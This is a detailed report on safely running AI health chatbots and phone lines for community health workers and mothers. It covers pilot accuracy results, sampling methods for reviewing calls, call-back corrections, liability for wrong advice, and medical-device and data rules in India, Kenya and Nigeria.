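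In a pilot from March to May 2024, Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions and judged the replies:

- 273 were accurate and complete
- 17 were accurate but incomplete
- 9 were inaccurate
- 75 were "I don't know"

Field workers, who were not clinicians, judged only 3% of the answers the chatbot gave to be inaccurate. Two doctors also marked answers and scored their accuracy at 94% and 85%. Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from conflicts in government-approved documents, such as different doses for the same medicine. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the chatbot to prioritise recent updates.

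Most of the "I don't know" replies came from errors in transcription or translation. The software translated "ASHA" as "hope", its meaning in Hindi, and transcribed "Antara", an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". Later, in the field, it turned a question about a newborn's slow breathing into one about the baby's "slow mother-in-law". The chatbot guessed what the ASHA had meant, but an operator should not rely on such guesses when a baby may have trouble breathing.

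The nurse-midwives received the original recording along with the transcript, so when the software wrote "devotional song" instead of "weight", they could listen to the question and answer it correctly. But they were often reluctant to play recordings in public. When the software wrote "BCC" for BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, one of them assumed it was a vaccine she did not know and ignored the question.

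From May to August 2024, 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives had access to the chatbot for 107 days, and the researchers interviewed the more active users after two months. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, more than half by tapping a question the chatbot suggested. The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions.

The system sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help with these 264 questions, and they accepted 1,491. Each question needed three replies but received an average of 2.3, and only 19 got a majority answer. The answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found the answer elsewhere. No nurse-midwife replied after 5 pm. Unlike an ASHA with her own phone, a caller who has returned a neighbour's phone can't receive a late answer, so a health line should transfer her to a person when the assistant has no answer.

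### Trust, workload and blame

The ASHAs first tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer, and some checked its replies with doctors or in handbooks. They found it reliable and gradually stopped checking, although their training had warned them that it could make mistakes. When its answer differed from a nurse-midwife's, they were more inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. Their trust increased further because it sometimes answered "I don't know."

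The ASHAs also valued being able to ask without a supervisor judging them. One had accidentally swapped the vaccines of two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She was relieved when the chatbot told her she could give the missed vaccines the next month. Otherwise, she said, she would have kept going back to the babies' homes to check on them. The researchers did not share the ASHAs' conversations with their supervisors, and this privacy probably led some women to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. An operator can preserve it in most cases by having a clinician outside the worker's chain of command read the questions and step in when a patient may be at risk.

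Most nurse-midwives saw no reward for the extra work, and some thought the questions too basic. They also feared embarrassment, and most ignored questions they couldn't answer. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. Others held back because the question lacked details, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the newborn, and they had no way to ask for them. A supervisor who expects blame has good reason to stay silent, no matter who is legally liable for a wrong answer.

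The chatbot thanked the nurse-midwives for every reply, even a wrong one, although they wanted to know the correct answer. Ramjee and colleagues suggest looking for ways to motivate the nurse-midwives, setting a daily limit on questions, and letting ASHAs rephrase a misheard question before it goes to anyone else. Ordinary supervision would also require telling each nurse-midwife which of her answers a doctor had corrected, and why.

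### Whether a majority is a sound authority

Asking several supervisors helps if each is more likely to be right than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, if each has a probability *p* of being right, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 90% when *p* is 80%. But if most supervisors share a misconception and *p* is only 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time. Asking five instead of three lowers this to 32%.

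Supervisors in one district have often had the same training, so they may well share misconceptions. One ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. The chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, but her nurse-midwife agreed with the ASHA. The researchers judged the chatbot correct. If supervisors had voted on this question, the nurse-midwife would presumably have chosen the wrong answer, and colleagues with the same training might have done the same.

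The votes were not always independent either. Two nurse-midwives who were neighbours discussed questions and answered them on each other's phones, so their two replies could be a single opinion. Voting may also leave out the most careful people. When an ASHA asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, one nurse-midwife did not reply because the answer depends on the pregnancy. If three less cautious colleagues had replied "half an hour", the system would have counted this as agreement.

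Ramjee and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 majority answers were correct, so we can't tell from their study whether the method is sound. They used majority answers because nurse-midwives have limited formal training, and they acknowledge that relying on the nurse-midwives worked less well than expected. Doctors approved new material before it entered the chatbot's document collection, but they did not have to approve a majority answer before it went to the ASHA.

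It would be safer to have a doctor approve each clinical answer before anyone receives it. Supervisors could still answer questions about local matters they know better than a doctor in the capital, such as which clinic has vaccines this week.

One doctor could easily have done this for the 20 ASHAs. Their 264 questions came to about two and a half a day, which would take less than 15 minutes at five minutes each. If all of India's 1.03 million ASHAs asked questions at the same rate, answering them would take about 1,300 doctors working eight hours a day. Many of those questions would be repeats or mishearings, so an operator could avoid most of the work by reusing approved answers and asking ASHAs to repeat garbled questions before sending them to a doctor.

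## Reviewing calls after launch and correcting wrong answers

A doctor can approve an answer that a health worker will read the next day, but nobody has time to approve one that an assistant composes during a call. The operator therefore has to find wrong answers afterwards, and callers will rarely report them. A woman wrongly told that her headache needs only rest has no reason to complain if she believes it, and if she falls ill a week later, she may not connect the illness with the call. The operator can conclude very little about safety from an absence of complaints.

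Calls still need review after launch, even if the service was tested beforehand, because a new service changes what people ask, and the test questions will gradually stop resembling the ones that come in. MATRI's 781 test questions came from an older service with scripted replies. In a randomised pilot on WhatsApp, Jha and colleagues found that users assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages over 14 days as users of the old service, and more often included details of their own case.

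### How many calls to review

The 3/*n* rule for clean test results also applies to live calls that reviewers draw at random. If a share *p* of all answers is harmful, the chance that *n* calls contain no harmful answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

Finding no harmful answers in 300 calls is therefore still consistent with a harm rate as high as 1%. At the 15,000 questions a day that NPR reports for PROMPTS, a 1% rate would mean 150 harmful answers a day. If the reviewers find one harmful answer, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

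The sample size also determines how long a repeated mistake goes unnoticed. In the earlier example, a wrong answer about headaches late in pregnancy affected one call in 500, or 210 a week on a service of that size. Reviewers who read 100 random calls a week have an 18% chance of drawing one each week. On average, they take five and a half weeks to find the mistake, and about 1,160 women hear it in that time. If they read 1,000 calls a week, the chance rises to 86% and about 240 women hear the mistake on average. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise the error when they see it.

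A small service may be able to review every health answer instead of a sample. The Zambian assistant AVA averaged about 1,000 questions a day in its first 20 months, of which perhaps 230 concerned health. If each review took five minutes, two or three clinicians could check all the health answers. At PROMPTS's volume, the same work would take about 156 people working eight hours a day.

These formulas hold only if the calls are a random sample, so software should draw them from all hours and days, including nights. Reading every call from one quiet afternoon is easier, but those callers may have had clearer phone lines than usual, or may all have reached the assistant before someone changed a document.

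### What a sample of 19 can decide

Health programmes often work with much smaller samples. Lot quality assurance sampling began in factories in the 1920s, according to *Are Patent Medicine Vendors Effective Agents in Malaria Control?*, which applied it to medicine sellers in the Nigerian state of Jigawa. For example, an inspector takes a few light bulbs from a batch, counts the defective ones and rejects the whole batch if there are more than a set number. Health researchers began using the method in the mid-1980s, treating a district or a supervisor's area as the batch. It needs few cases because it only sorts areas into acceptable and unacceptable, without estimating how good each one is.

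As *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* explains, the designer chooses a level of performance that should pass, a level that should fail, and the acceptable risk of a wrong verdict at each. These choices determine the sample size and pass mark. A common design, which suits a supervisor with one afternoon per district, checks 19 cases and passes the area if at least 13 are correct. An area that gets 80% of cases right will pass about 93% of the time, and one that gets 50% right will pass about 8% of the time.

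Stricter standards require checking more cases. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* describes a plan to check whether HIV clinics' registers matched their patients' treatment cards. The plan was designed to pass clinics with 95% agreement and fail those with 85%, which required checking 76 cards and allowing at most six mismatches. Only clinics that failed would get a full review.

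The standard design usually misses rare harm. If 1% of an assistant's answers are harmful, a random sample of 19 calls will contain no harmful answers 83% of the time. The pass mark also allows six bad answers in 19, so an operator that used it unchanged would almost always pass an assistant that harmed one caller in ten. In the table, each percentage is the chance that the assistant passes.

| Calls reviewed | Harmful answers allowed | If 0.2% are harmful | If 1% are harmful | If 10% are harmful |
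|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 76 | 6 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 35% |
| 300 | 0 | 55% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 775 | 3 | 93% | 5% | Under 1% |

The rules in the last two rows are equally good at stopping an assistant with a 1% harm rate. But the rule that allows no harmful answers in 300 calls would also fail a much safer assistant nearly half the time. Operators who get frequent false alarms will start to ignore their own reviews. Reviewing 775 calls largely avoids these false alarms.

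Samples of 19 are still useful for finding faults that should be obvious if they exist, such as failing to ask whether the caller is pregnant, giving the explanation before the instruction, or transcribing the main symptom incorrectly. An operator that works in ten languages could check 19 calls in each, 190 in total, to learn which languages need attention first.

### Using a model grader to choose calls

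Random review wastes most of the clinicians' time, because nearly every call they read is harmless. A model grader can read every call and pick out the suspicious ones, provided the operator has checked the grader against its own clinicians. The operator also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged calls to find out what the grader misses.

Suppose the service takes 10,000 calls in a week and the grader flags 500. Clinicians review all 500, along with a random 500 of the other 9,500.

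| Group | Calls | Reviewed | Harmful answers found | Estimated harmful answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 500 | 2 | 38 (roughly 5 to 137) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 62 | 98 (roughly 65 to 197) |

Two harmful answers in 500 is 0.4%, and 0.4% of 9,500 is 38. The grader therefore caught 60 of about 98 harmful answers, or 61%. Because the estimate of missed answers rests on only two cases, the true share caught could be from 30% to 92%. An operator that read only the flagged calls would have reported a harm rate of 0.6% when the best estimate is nearly 1%.

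If the clinicians had instead read 1,000 calls at random, they would have found about ten harmful answers and estimated roughly 50 to 180 for the week. The grader barely improves the operator's estimate of the overall harm rate, but it lets the operator find 62 women to ring back instead of ten for the same 83 hours of work. For a more precise estimate, the operator has to read more unflagged calls. Finding eight harmful answers in 2,000 unflagged calls would narrow the range for missed ones from 5–137 to about 16–75.

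Because so much depends on those two calls, reviewers' mistakes matter. If clinicians wrongly marked one safe answer in 250 as harmful, they would find two "harmful" answers in 500 even if the grader had missed nothing. A second clinician should check each answer marked harmful in the random sample. Reviewers can also be too lenient with calls they know the grader has passed, so the operator should mix them with flagged calls and hide the flags.

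A real harm rate could be well above the 1% in these examples. Agweyu and colleagues found a rate of 7.8% in the Kenyan clinics, with a 95% range of 6.5% to 9.3%, and they needed 1,469 records to get a range that narrow.

### Calls that need extra review

A random sample contains few of the calls most likely to go wrong. If 300 of the 9,500 unflagged calls are in a less common language, a random sample of 500 will include about 16 of them. Even if reviewers find no harmful answers in those 16, up to 17% of answers in that language could be harmful. If they reviewed 100 calls in that language and found no harmful answers, the limit would fall to about 3%.

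The operator should take extra calls from at least these groups:

- calls that mention a danger sign, or a symptom that can go with one, which the assistant treated as routine
- calls about medicines, doses and newborns
- calls in languages or accents with little recorded speech
- very short calls, and calls in which the line dropped during the answer
- questions that got no answer

Very short calls can look harmless in a log because they contain so little text. But a caller may have hung up because the assistant misheard her, or the line may have dropped after the reassurance and before the warning. Reviewers can also easily overlook unanswered questions. Deshpande reports a 95% response rate for AVA, which leaves about 31,000 questions unanswered. Many of these may have been silence, since early users often sent "empty" questions because they did not understand how the service worked. A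 reviewer has to listen to the audio to know.

Finding missed emergencies requires the largest samples. In the earlier example, where 2% of calls were urgent and triage worked as well as MATRI's, one unflagged call in 370 was a missed emergency. Clinicians would have to read about 1,100 unflagged calls, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Searching for calls that mention headache, bleeding, fever or movement will find more missed emergencies per hour, but it won't find those in which the software misheard the symptom.

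When reviewers check extra calls from one group, they must estimate the number of harmful answers separately for that group and for the remaining calls, then add the two estimates. Suppose the random 500 contain two harmful answers, neither in the less common language, and 100 extra calls in that language contain five. Estimating separately gives about 13 harmful answers in the less common language and 38 in the rest, or 51 among all 9,500 calls. Pooling the samples would give seven in 600, which would wrongly imply a total of 111.

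### Repeating tests when the model changes

An assistant's answers can change suddenly when its language model, speech software, instructions or documents change. The operator should record which version of each was used for every answer. If the model's supplier lets customers stay on a specific dated version, the operator should do so until it has tested the next one.

Live review would be slow to catch a bad change. If the harm rate doubled from 1% to 2%, reviewers would need about 2,300 random calls from before the change and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 calls a week, reviewing the second set would take 16 days. By then, a service answering 15,000 questions a day would have given about 2,400 more harmful answers than at the old rate.

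The operator should first run the new version on the whole pre-launch test, in every language and from recorded speech. The test should also include every question that has led to a harmful answer found by reviewers since launch, worded in several ways. The operator can then give the new version to perhaps one caller in 20, have clinicians read all its answers about danger signs, and keep the old version ready in case they find a problem.

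Simple counts can give an early warning because they use every call. PROMPTS flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. With 15,000 messages a day, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than 0.4 percentage points, so a drop to 6% would stand out within a day. The drop might mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies, and clinicians would have to read the calls to find out which. The share of "I don't know" replies and the average length of answers are just as easy to track.

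If the number of flags falls by half after the operator replaces both the model grader and the assistant in the same week, the operator can't tell whether the answers improved or the new grader is more lenient. The operator should change one at a time, and have the old and new graders score the same past calls before switching graders.

### CHEWA

The most thorough review of a live voice service is in Nigeria. CHEWA, the Community Health Extension Worker Assistant, is a toll-free hotline that health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states can call from a basic phone while treating a patient. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a study with Viamo in which 100 workers would use the hotline for about 3,000 patient encounters, starting on 26 June 2025.

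A panel of medical experts follows the calls on a live dashboard and reviews the transcripts within the hour. If they judge an answer unsafe, an expert phones the worker with the correct information. The worker then follows an agreed procedure to reach the patient and correct the diagnosis and treatment.

An hour is soon enough to correct many mistakes. A patient with the wrong tablets, for example, will have taken one dose at most. But an hour may be too long for a woman who is bleeding heavily, so a review like this can't replace triage during the call. Because the panel reads transcripts, it may also miss cases where the software misheard the worker.

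If none of the 3,000 encounters produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be up to 0.1%. If 1% did, the experts would make about 30 call-backs, so they would spend far more time reviewing than correcting. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), a summary of the study protocol, presents the AI as a way to support these workers without the doctors that a telephone consultation service needs. During the trial, though, experts still review the calls. To review 15,000 calls a day within the hour at five minutes each, an operator would need 52 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 220 full-time staff. A larger service could apply the one-hour limit only to the calls that its model grader rates most dangerous.

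PATH does not appear to have published any results from CHEWA. Its project page, *Large language models for health equity*, lists only the protocol and the launch announcement for Nigeria. Miller's *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, a newsletter survey of 44 such programmes, includes no CHEWA results either. It does report that in PATH's silent trial in Rwanda, community health workers' own referral decisions were right 97.9% of the time and no language model did better.

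When CHEWA's results appear, the most useful numbers for other operators will be how often an answer was unsafe, how often the expert reached the worker, and how often anyone reached the patient before she had acted on the advice. Good results would apply only partly to mothers who call for themselves. Each worker in the study is known by name, uses her own phone, and may know where her patient lives, whereas these mothers have no worker who can go and find them.

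### Reaching a mother again

The best evidence on how often such a woman would answer a call comes from Kilkari, India's prerecorded messaging service. *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes* (Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues, 2022) analysed Kilkari's system records for 2018, when the service gained 4.1 million new subscribers in 13 states.

About 80% of the numbers that Kilkari rang answered at least one of the first six calls, and Kilkari stopped ringing the rest. If each number's chance of an answer was the same for every call, a single attempt succeeded at least 24% of the time on average. The rate could have been much higher if some phones were nearly always on and others were never reachable. An operator should plan on several attempts, and for a dangerous error it has to make them within an hour or two, not over six weeks.

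Only 39% of the subscribers Kilkari had reached were still enrolled a year after the birth. Kilkari removed about 13% because they had not answered for six weeks in a row, and about 41% because they had listened to less than a quarter of each message for six weeks. A woman who receives a correction may well hang up just as early, so the instruction has to come in the first sentence.

Kilkari's records also contain indirect evidence of shared phones. Its system rejected 9.5 million records that year, 40% of them because the phone number was a duplicate. Some of these duplicates probably came from women in one household who gave the same number, but others may have come from the same woman being registered twice. Mohan and colleagues warn that the person who answers may not be a pregnant woman or new mother.

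In a 2010 market survey, nearly 40% of Indian subscribers said they changed their number every two years. If people change numbers at a steady rate, about 2% of numbers will go out of use in a month and 12% in six months. This would hardly affect a same-day call-back, but it would matter if the operator discovered an error six months later. By then, a pregnant caller may also have given birth or lost the baby. Only 31% of women who joined Kilkari during pregnancy had a birth date added to their record. A nurse who calls weeks later should therefore ask how the woman is before mentioning a baby.

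A health line should be better than Kilkari at reaching people by phone on the day of the call, because the caller has just used the number, while Kilkari took its numbers from government registers with many errors. The health line loses this advantage when the caller gives back a borrowed phone. The best time for a second attempt is probably the same time of day as her first call, since she may have the phone again then.

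Call-backs also reduce callers' anonymity. In Deshpande's interviews, users in Zambia who shared a phone felt safe because nobody could trace a particular question to their number. To ring back, an operator has to keep a record linking the two. It can limit the intrusion by asking at the end of each health call, "May a nurse ring this number if we need to correct something?" and letting the caller press a key for yes or no. The caller could also choose a two-digit code, so that the nurse can confirm she has the right woman without mentioning the question. The operator should delete the record after a fixed period, long enough for reviewers to find most errors. If a caller says no, the service should be readier to recommend a clinic visit, because nobody will be able to correct its advice.

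### What a correction should say

Some errors don't justify a call, because a call can alarm a woman or expose her to questions from whoever owns the phone. These suggested limits follow the classes of harm used for grading before launch.

| Error | Time limit | Who acts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | One hour from discovery | A nurse rings | A community health worker goes to the house that day, if the caller named her village |
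| Serious | Same day | A nurse or trained agent rings | Further attempts over two days, at the hour of the first call |
| Minor | None | The operator corrects the source | No further action |

Once the nurse knows she is speaking to the right person, she should give the new instruction, say which advice to drop and admit the mistake. For the woman with the headache and swollen feet, she might say, "Please go to the clinic today to have your blood pressure measured. This morning our service told you to rest at home. That advice was wrong, and it was our mistake."

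The nurse should then ask how the woman feels now and what she has done since the first call. Someone who has already taken a wrong medicine, or given it to her baby, may need different care from someone who has not. The nurse also has to ask whether the woman passed the advice on, because a sister with the same complaint may be following it. The nurse should end the call with the teach-back question about what the woman will do next.

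A woman who receives a correction has heard two confident voices disagree and cannot tell which is right. Because the second is a stranger who rang her, some women will suspect fraud. The nurse can invite her to ring the health line's usual number and choose the option for a nurse, who can see the open case and repeat the instruction. This call must be free. Users of the Zambian hotline pay a small charge after ten free calls a month, so a woman might otherwise have to pay to check a correction.

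Reviewers can be wrong too, and they do the most harm when they wrongly tell a woman to stay at home. The nurse should call at once to send a woman to a clinic, but should get another clinician's agreement before telling her to cancel a visit or stop a medicine.

### Tracing everyone who heard the same error

One harmful answer in a sample of calls usually means that other callers heard something similar. Before staff start calling people back, the operator should stop the assistant from repeating the answer, either by transferring questions on that subject to a person or by playing a recorded answer that experts have approved.

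How to find other callers affected by an error depends on its cause, so the log has to include the audio, the transcript, the passages the software retrieved, the version of each component and the final answer.

- If a document was wrong, the operator can list every call for which the software retrieved that passage.
- If the fault began with a new model or a new instruction, it can list every call on the subject since the change.
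- If the software misheard a word, it can search for other transcripts in which the same mistake is likely, such as women "five months" pregnant who report that the baby is moving less.

Missing warnings are the hardest errors to trace, because there are no wrong words to search for. The operator has to search the callers' questions. For example, if some answers left out the advice to go to a clinic for a headache in pregnancy, the operator has to find every caller who reported one and check which answers lacked that advice. Software that searches by meaning will find "my head is splitting" as well as "headache". A clinician should test the search on calls already known to contain the error, to see how many it misses.

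Suppose the operator mistakenly removed the line about headaches from a document ten days ago, and 30 women a day have since rung about headaches late in pregnancy. The search returns about 300 calls. Reading them all before ringing anyone would take 25 hours, and some of the women may have pre-eclampsia. The nurses should start ringing immediately, beginning with the most recent calls and with anyone who also mentioned swelling or blurred sight. A few women will get an unnecessary call because the assistant had given them the right advice anyway. At about six minutes per call, five nurses could ring all 300 once in a working day.

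If the women answer as often as Kilkari's subscribers did, about 60 will not pick up even after six attempts. To reach them, the operator can play a short recording at the start of every call to the line: "If you rang in the last ten days about a headache in pregnancy, please go to a clinic today." The recording requires no names or numbers and can also reach women who refused a call-back, but only if they ring again. Community health workers can pass on the same message and ask about headaches on their next visits, and local radio can reach households that the health workers will not visit that week.

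The operator may have to report figures to a health authority, so it should record how many women heard the error, how many spoke to a nurse, how many had already acted on the advice and how many were never found. It should also run all 300 original questions through the corrected assistant before letting it answer questions about headaches again. If the assistant still omits the warning from some answers, the missing line was not the only cause.

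## Assigning responsibility for wrong advice

Ringing back 300 women limits the damage from a missing warning, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for harm to a woman the nurses reach too late. Suppose the woman with the headache and swollen feet rested as the assistant had told her to, had a fit two nights later and lost her baby. The operator's log shows that several parties were involved. The speech software dropped "bad" from "a bad headache". The health ministry had approved the guideline on pregnancy care, but the operator's software split it into passages, separating the warning about headaches from the text on swelling. The model based its answer only on the text on swelling. The next morning a nurse read the transcript and marked the answer safe, and a community health worker (CHW) told the woman that the assistant was usually right.

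### Who could have prevented it

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | Duty it could bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's general behaviour, and when versions change | Its own test results, but not this caller or the operator's documents | Disclose known weaknesses in each language and give notice of changes |
| Speech supplier | The transcript and the voice | Error rates by language, and which words were doubtful | Publish those rates and mark doubtful words |
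| Operator | Documents, instructions, tests, staffing, and whether the line is open | Everything in the log | Answer to the caller first, and prove that it tested the whole call |
| Ministry | The guideline and its own endorsement | Whether the guideline is clear, and what the operator reports | Settle conflicts, attach conditions to its endorsement and withdraw it if they are broken |
| Reviewing nurse | Her verdict on the calls she receives | The transcript, and the audio if she has time | Apply the standard honestly and report what she can't judge |
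| CHW | What she says and does at the house | The woman's condition, but not how the answer arose | Follow the national protocol and report what she sees |

Each party can say that another should have caught the mistake. According to the World Health Organization's guidance on models that handle text, sound and images, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), developers may demand that the organisations using their models bear the liability, and those organisations may blame the developer's training data. Either may also argue that a regulator's approval ended its responsibility.

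The operator should answer to the woman first, because it alone could have protected her from every other party's mistake. If it had played a recorded warning about headaches after each answer on pregnancy, she would have heard it whatever the transcript contained. The operator can then recover money from a supplier that hid a fault or changed its software without notice, if their contract allows it. But a small nonprofit has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, so a ministry or major funder could negotiate once for many operators. The WHO guidance also suggests that governments use their purchasing power to demand quality checks and outside audits, especially where no regulator can enforce them.

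A Canadian tribunal reached a similar view in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), after the airline's website chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and argued that the customer could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. The ruling does not bind courts in Nairobi or Delhi, and it concerns an airfare rather than a health service. But if a literate customer does not have to check a chatbot's answer against the rest of a website, there seems little reason to require checking from a caller who has no way to do it.

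She would also struggle to prove her case, because she has no copy of the answer and may not know who runs the line or that a language model was involved. The WHO guidance describes a remedy from a proposed EU directive on AI liability. If a party had breached a relevant duty and the AI's output had probably contributed to the harm, the court would presume that the breach caused the harm unless the party showed otherwise. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but a ministry could still endorse only operators that accept the same presumption in their own complaints process.

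### How blame reaches the least powerful person

The nurse and the community health worker are the easiest to blame, because the log contains the nurse's name beside the word "safe" and the family knows where the health worker lives. Neither chose the model or set the number of calls to review.

If a nurse reviews 500 calls a week, 1% of the answers are harmful, and she catches nine in ten of those, she will still miss about one every two weeks. An operator that disciplined her for each miss would soon lose its reviewers or have ones who marked every answer unsafe. Even without any threat of punishment, the nurse-midwives supporting ASHABot stayed silent partly because they feared embarrassment.

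The rules can add to this pressure. India's national plan, the *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India (SAHI)* (2026), recommends allocating liability case by case, depending on whether the developer, deployer, service provider or user caused the harm. A CHW who consults an assistant is a user, and so is a mother who calls one. The strategy makes compliance with safety standards the basis for deciding liability, which helps a worker who followed her protocol. But it would be perverse to hold a caller partly liable for believing an answer she could not check.

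Under section 35 of the Parliament of Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023), a person who loses health data commits an offence that can lead to prison, and the section has no exception for honest mistakes. Section 55 protects staff of the national Digital Health Agency from personal liability for what they do in good faith, but the Act gives no such protection to a clinic nurse who mislays a list of callers.

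It is sometimes fair to hold individuals responsible. A nurse who ignores an urgent flag because her shift is ending has done wrong, whatever the software did. Before blaming anyone, the operator should ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to act differently. In the example, the nurse lacked the information because the transcript she saw omitted the word "bad". The CHW could have asked about the woman's sight, but if the service carried the ministry's name, she had some reason to trust it.

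CHWs also need to know whether to follow the assistant or the national protocol when the two conflict. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in pilots of voice assistants in Rwanda, the AI's recommendations sometimes conflicted with national referral rules, which raised questions about accountability. The ministry should state in writing that the national protocol takes priority, and that no worker will be punished for following it against the assistant's advice. If the assistant is more cautious than the protocol, the worker should still be free to refer the patient.

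Corrections need similar protection. An operator that makes a call-back like those in CHEWA's procedure admits a mistake, so its lawyers may advise against calling. The ministry can counter this by counting a prompt correction in the operator's favour and treating failure to correct a known error as a serious breach.

### When an information service becomes a medical device

Many operators say their assistants provide information and do not diagnose. Whether medical device law still applies to them depends mainly on what the service is for. India's drug and device regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), issued its final *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). Under this guidance, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as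 diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. The guidance describes the existing 2017 rules and is not itself law.

What the maker writes in labels, instructions and promotional material counts as part of its intention. An operator that promises in its brochure to detect danger signs has probably described a medical purpose, even if it tells callers that its line gives no medical advice. The guidance exempts software solely for teaching, and general wellness software whose stated purpose does not refer to any disease. Recordings about diet in pregnancy would probably be exempt, but an assistant that hears a woman's symptoms and tells her what to do probably would not.

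A device's risk class, from A (low) to D (high), depends on how serious the condition is and how directly the software's output leads to action. The guidance does not discuss health lines, so the examples below are inferences from its general table.

| What the line does | Role under the guidance | Class if the condition is serious | Class if it is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what pre-eclampsia is | Informs care, unless the exemption for teaching applies | A | B |
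| Asks about danger signs and sends the caller to a clinic | Drives care, which includes triage | B | C |
| Names a medicine and dose for her to take now | Treats | C | D |

A "does not diagnose" statement may therefore lower the line's class, but triage alone makes it a device. The guidance also allows the regulator to treat a serious condition as critical when people without clinical training use the software without professional support. One reason for separating serious from critical conditions is that a slower illness gives the user a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. By that logic, a line for callers who can't notice such errors belongs in the higher class, and an operator with nurses on duty has a better case for the lower one.

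The WHO guidance reports that chatbots giving medical advice would probably count as medical devices under EU and US standards, and that disclaimers on tools for clinicians do not exempt them from device law. It also cites a regulator's view that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its maker makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted for medicine probably is one. A small organisation that builds a health line on a general-purpose model can therefore be subject to device law even when the company that made the model is not.

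This gives operators a bad incentive. An operator could remove the questions about danger signs, call what remains "health education" and try to avoid regulation. Women would still ring about headaches, but the service would be more dangerous. Regulators should therefore look at what callers ask and what the assistant answers, as well as the stated purpose. An operator that adds triage to a line already answering such questions should not face a heavier regulatory burden than one that leaves it out.

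### What the rules now require

A licence in India brings several duties that suit a health line. The licence holder needs approval before making changes that affect safety, which would cover many replacements of the underlying model. It must watch for falling performance and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes with high confidence. It must report a suspected unexpected serious adverse event within 15 days, and tell the regulator immediately if it has reason to believe the software is unsafe. The duty to report immediately matters more on a busy service, because if 30 women a day heard the same wrong answer, 450 would hear it in 15 days.

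Other duties are written for services with a screen. CDSCO suggests displaying the label on a landing page or through a web address, so a phone service would have to read the essential parts aloud. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) suits callers better because it lets people choose to receive a consent request in English or any of 22 Indian languages.

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board has written a guideline on medical device software, but reports disagree on whether it is still a draft. The newspaper The Star (2026) reported in April that the board had published it. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) described it as a draft that same month, as did *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) in May. An operator should ask the board which version applies. The reports agree that the rules become stricter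 as the possible harm grows and continue to apply after launch. Ngugi lists symptom checkers among the software covered, while The Star reports that most exercise, sleep and nutrition apps are exempt. Ouma adds that developers must be able to trace an error to the data and software version behind it, and must send the regulator yearly updates.

The Digital Health Act is already law, although the High Court declared it unconstitutional in 2024 and the Court of Appeal then suspended that ruling. Section 41 allows only licensed health providers and facilities to offer health services by mobile phone. A technology company advising callers would therefore need a licensed clinician or clinic as a partner, and that partner could lose its licence.

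Section 47 is harder to comply with because it permits sharing personal health information outside Kenya only for health tourism, meaning travel abroad for treatment. An operator that sends a caller's words to a model on a foreign server may therefore break the law. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board's head of devices also told The Star that developers must show they will store data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. An operator could protect callers' privacy by hosting an open model in Kenya, but callers would be less safe if that model missed more emergencies than the foreign one. The operator should compare the two models on its own test questions and take the result to the regulator before launch. Nigeria has had a related debate because PATH's partners there stored calls to the CHEWA hotline on cloud systems that outside organisations manage.

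Nigeria's medicines regulator, NAFDAC, has *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device SaMD in Nigeria*, so before opening a line there, an operator should ask whether it has to register. Nigeria's Data Protection Act (2023) accepts oral consent, which removes one obstacle for callers who can't write.

The EU AI Act goes further, but its main duties have not begun. According to PATH's summary, developers of health AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk must document their training data, ensure human oversight and monitor the product after release. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and the duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. An operator in Kano or Patna can ask a supplier that sells in Europe for the documents the Act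 requires.

### Consent and recordings

Callers need to give consent by voice or keypad, and the request has to be short. For example, the line could say, "A computer answers this line, and it can be wrong. We record calls so that a nurse can check them. Press 1 to go on or 2 for a nurse." This message takes about ten seconds. If a caller presses nothing, the line should transfer her to the nurse, because she may be holding a child who is having a fit.

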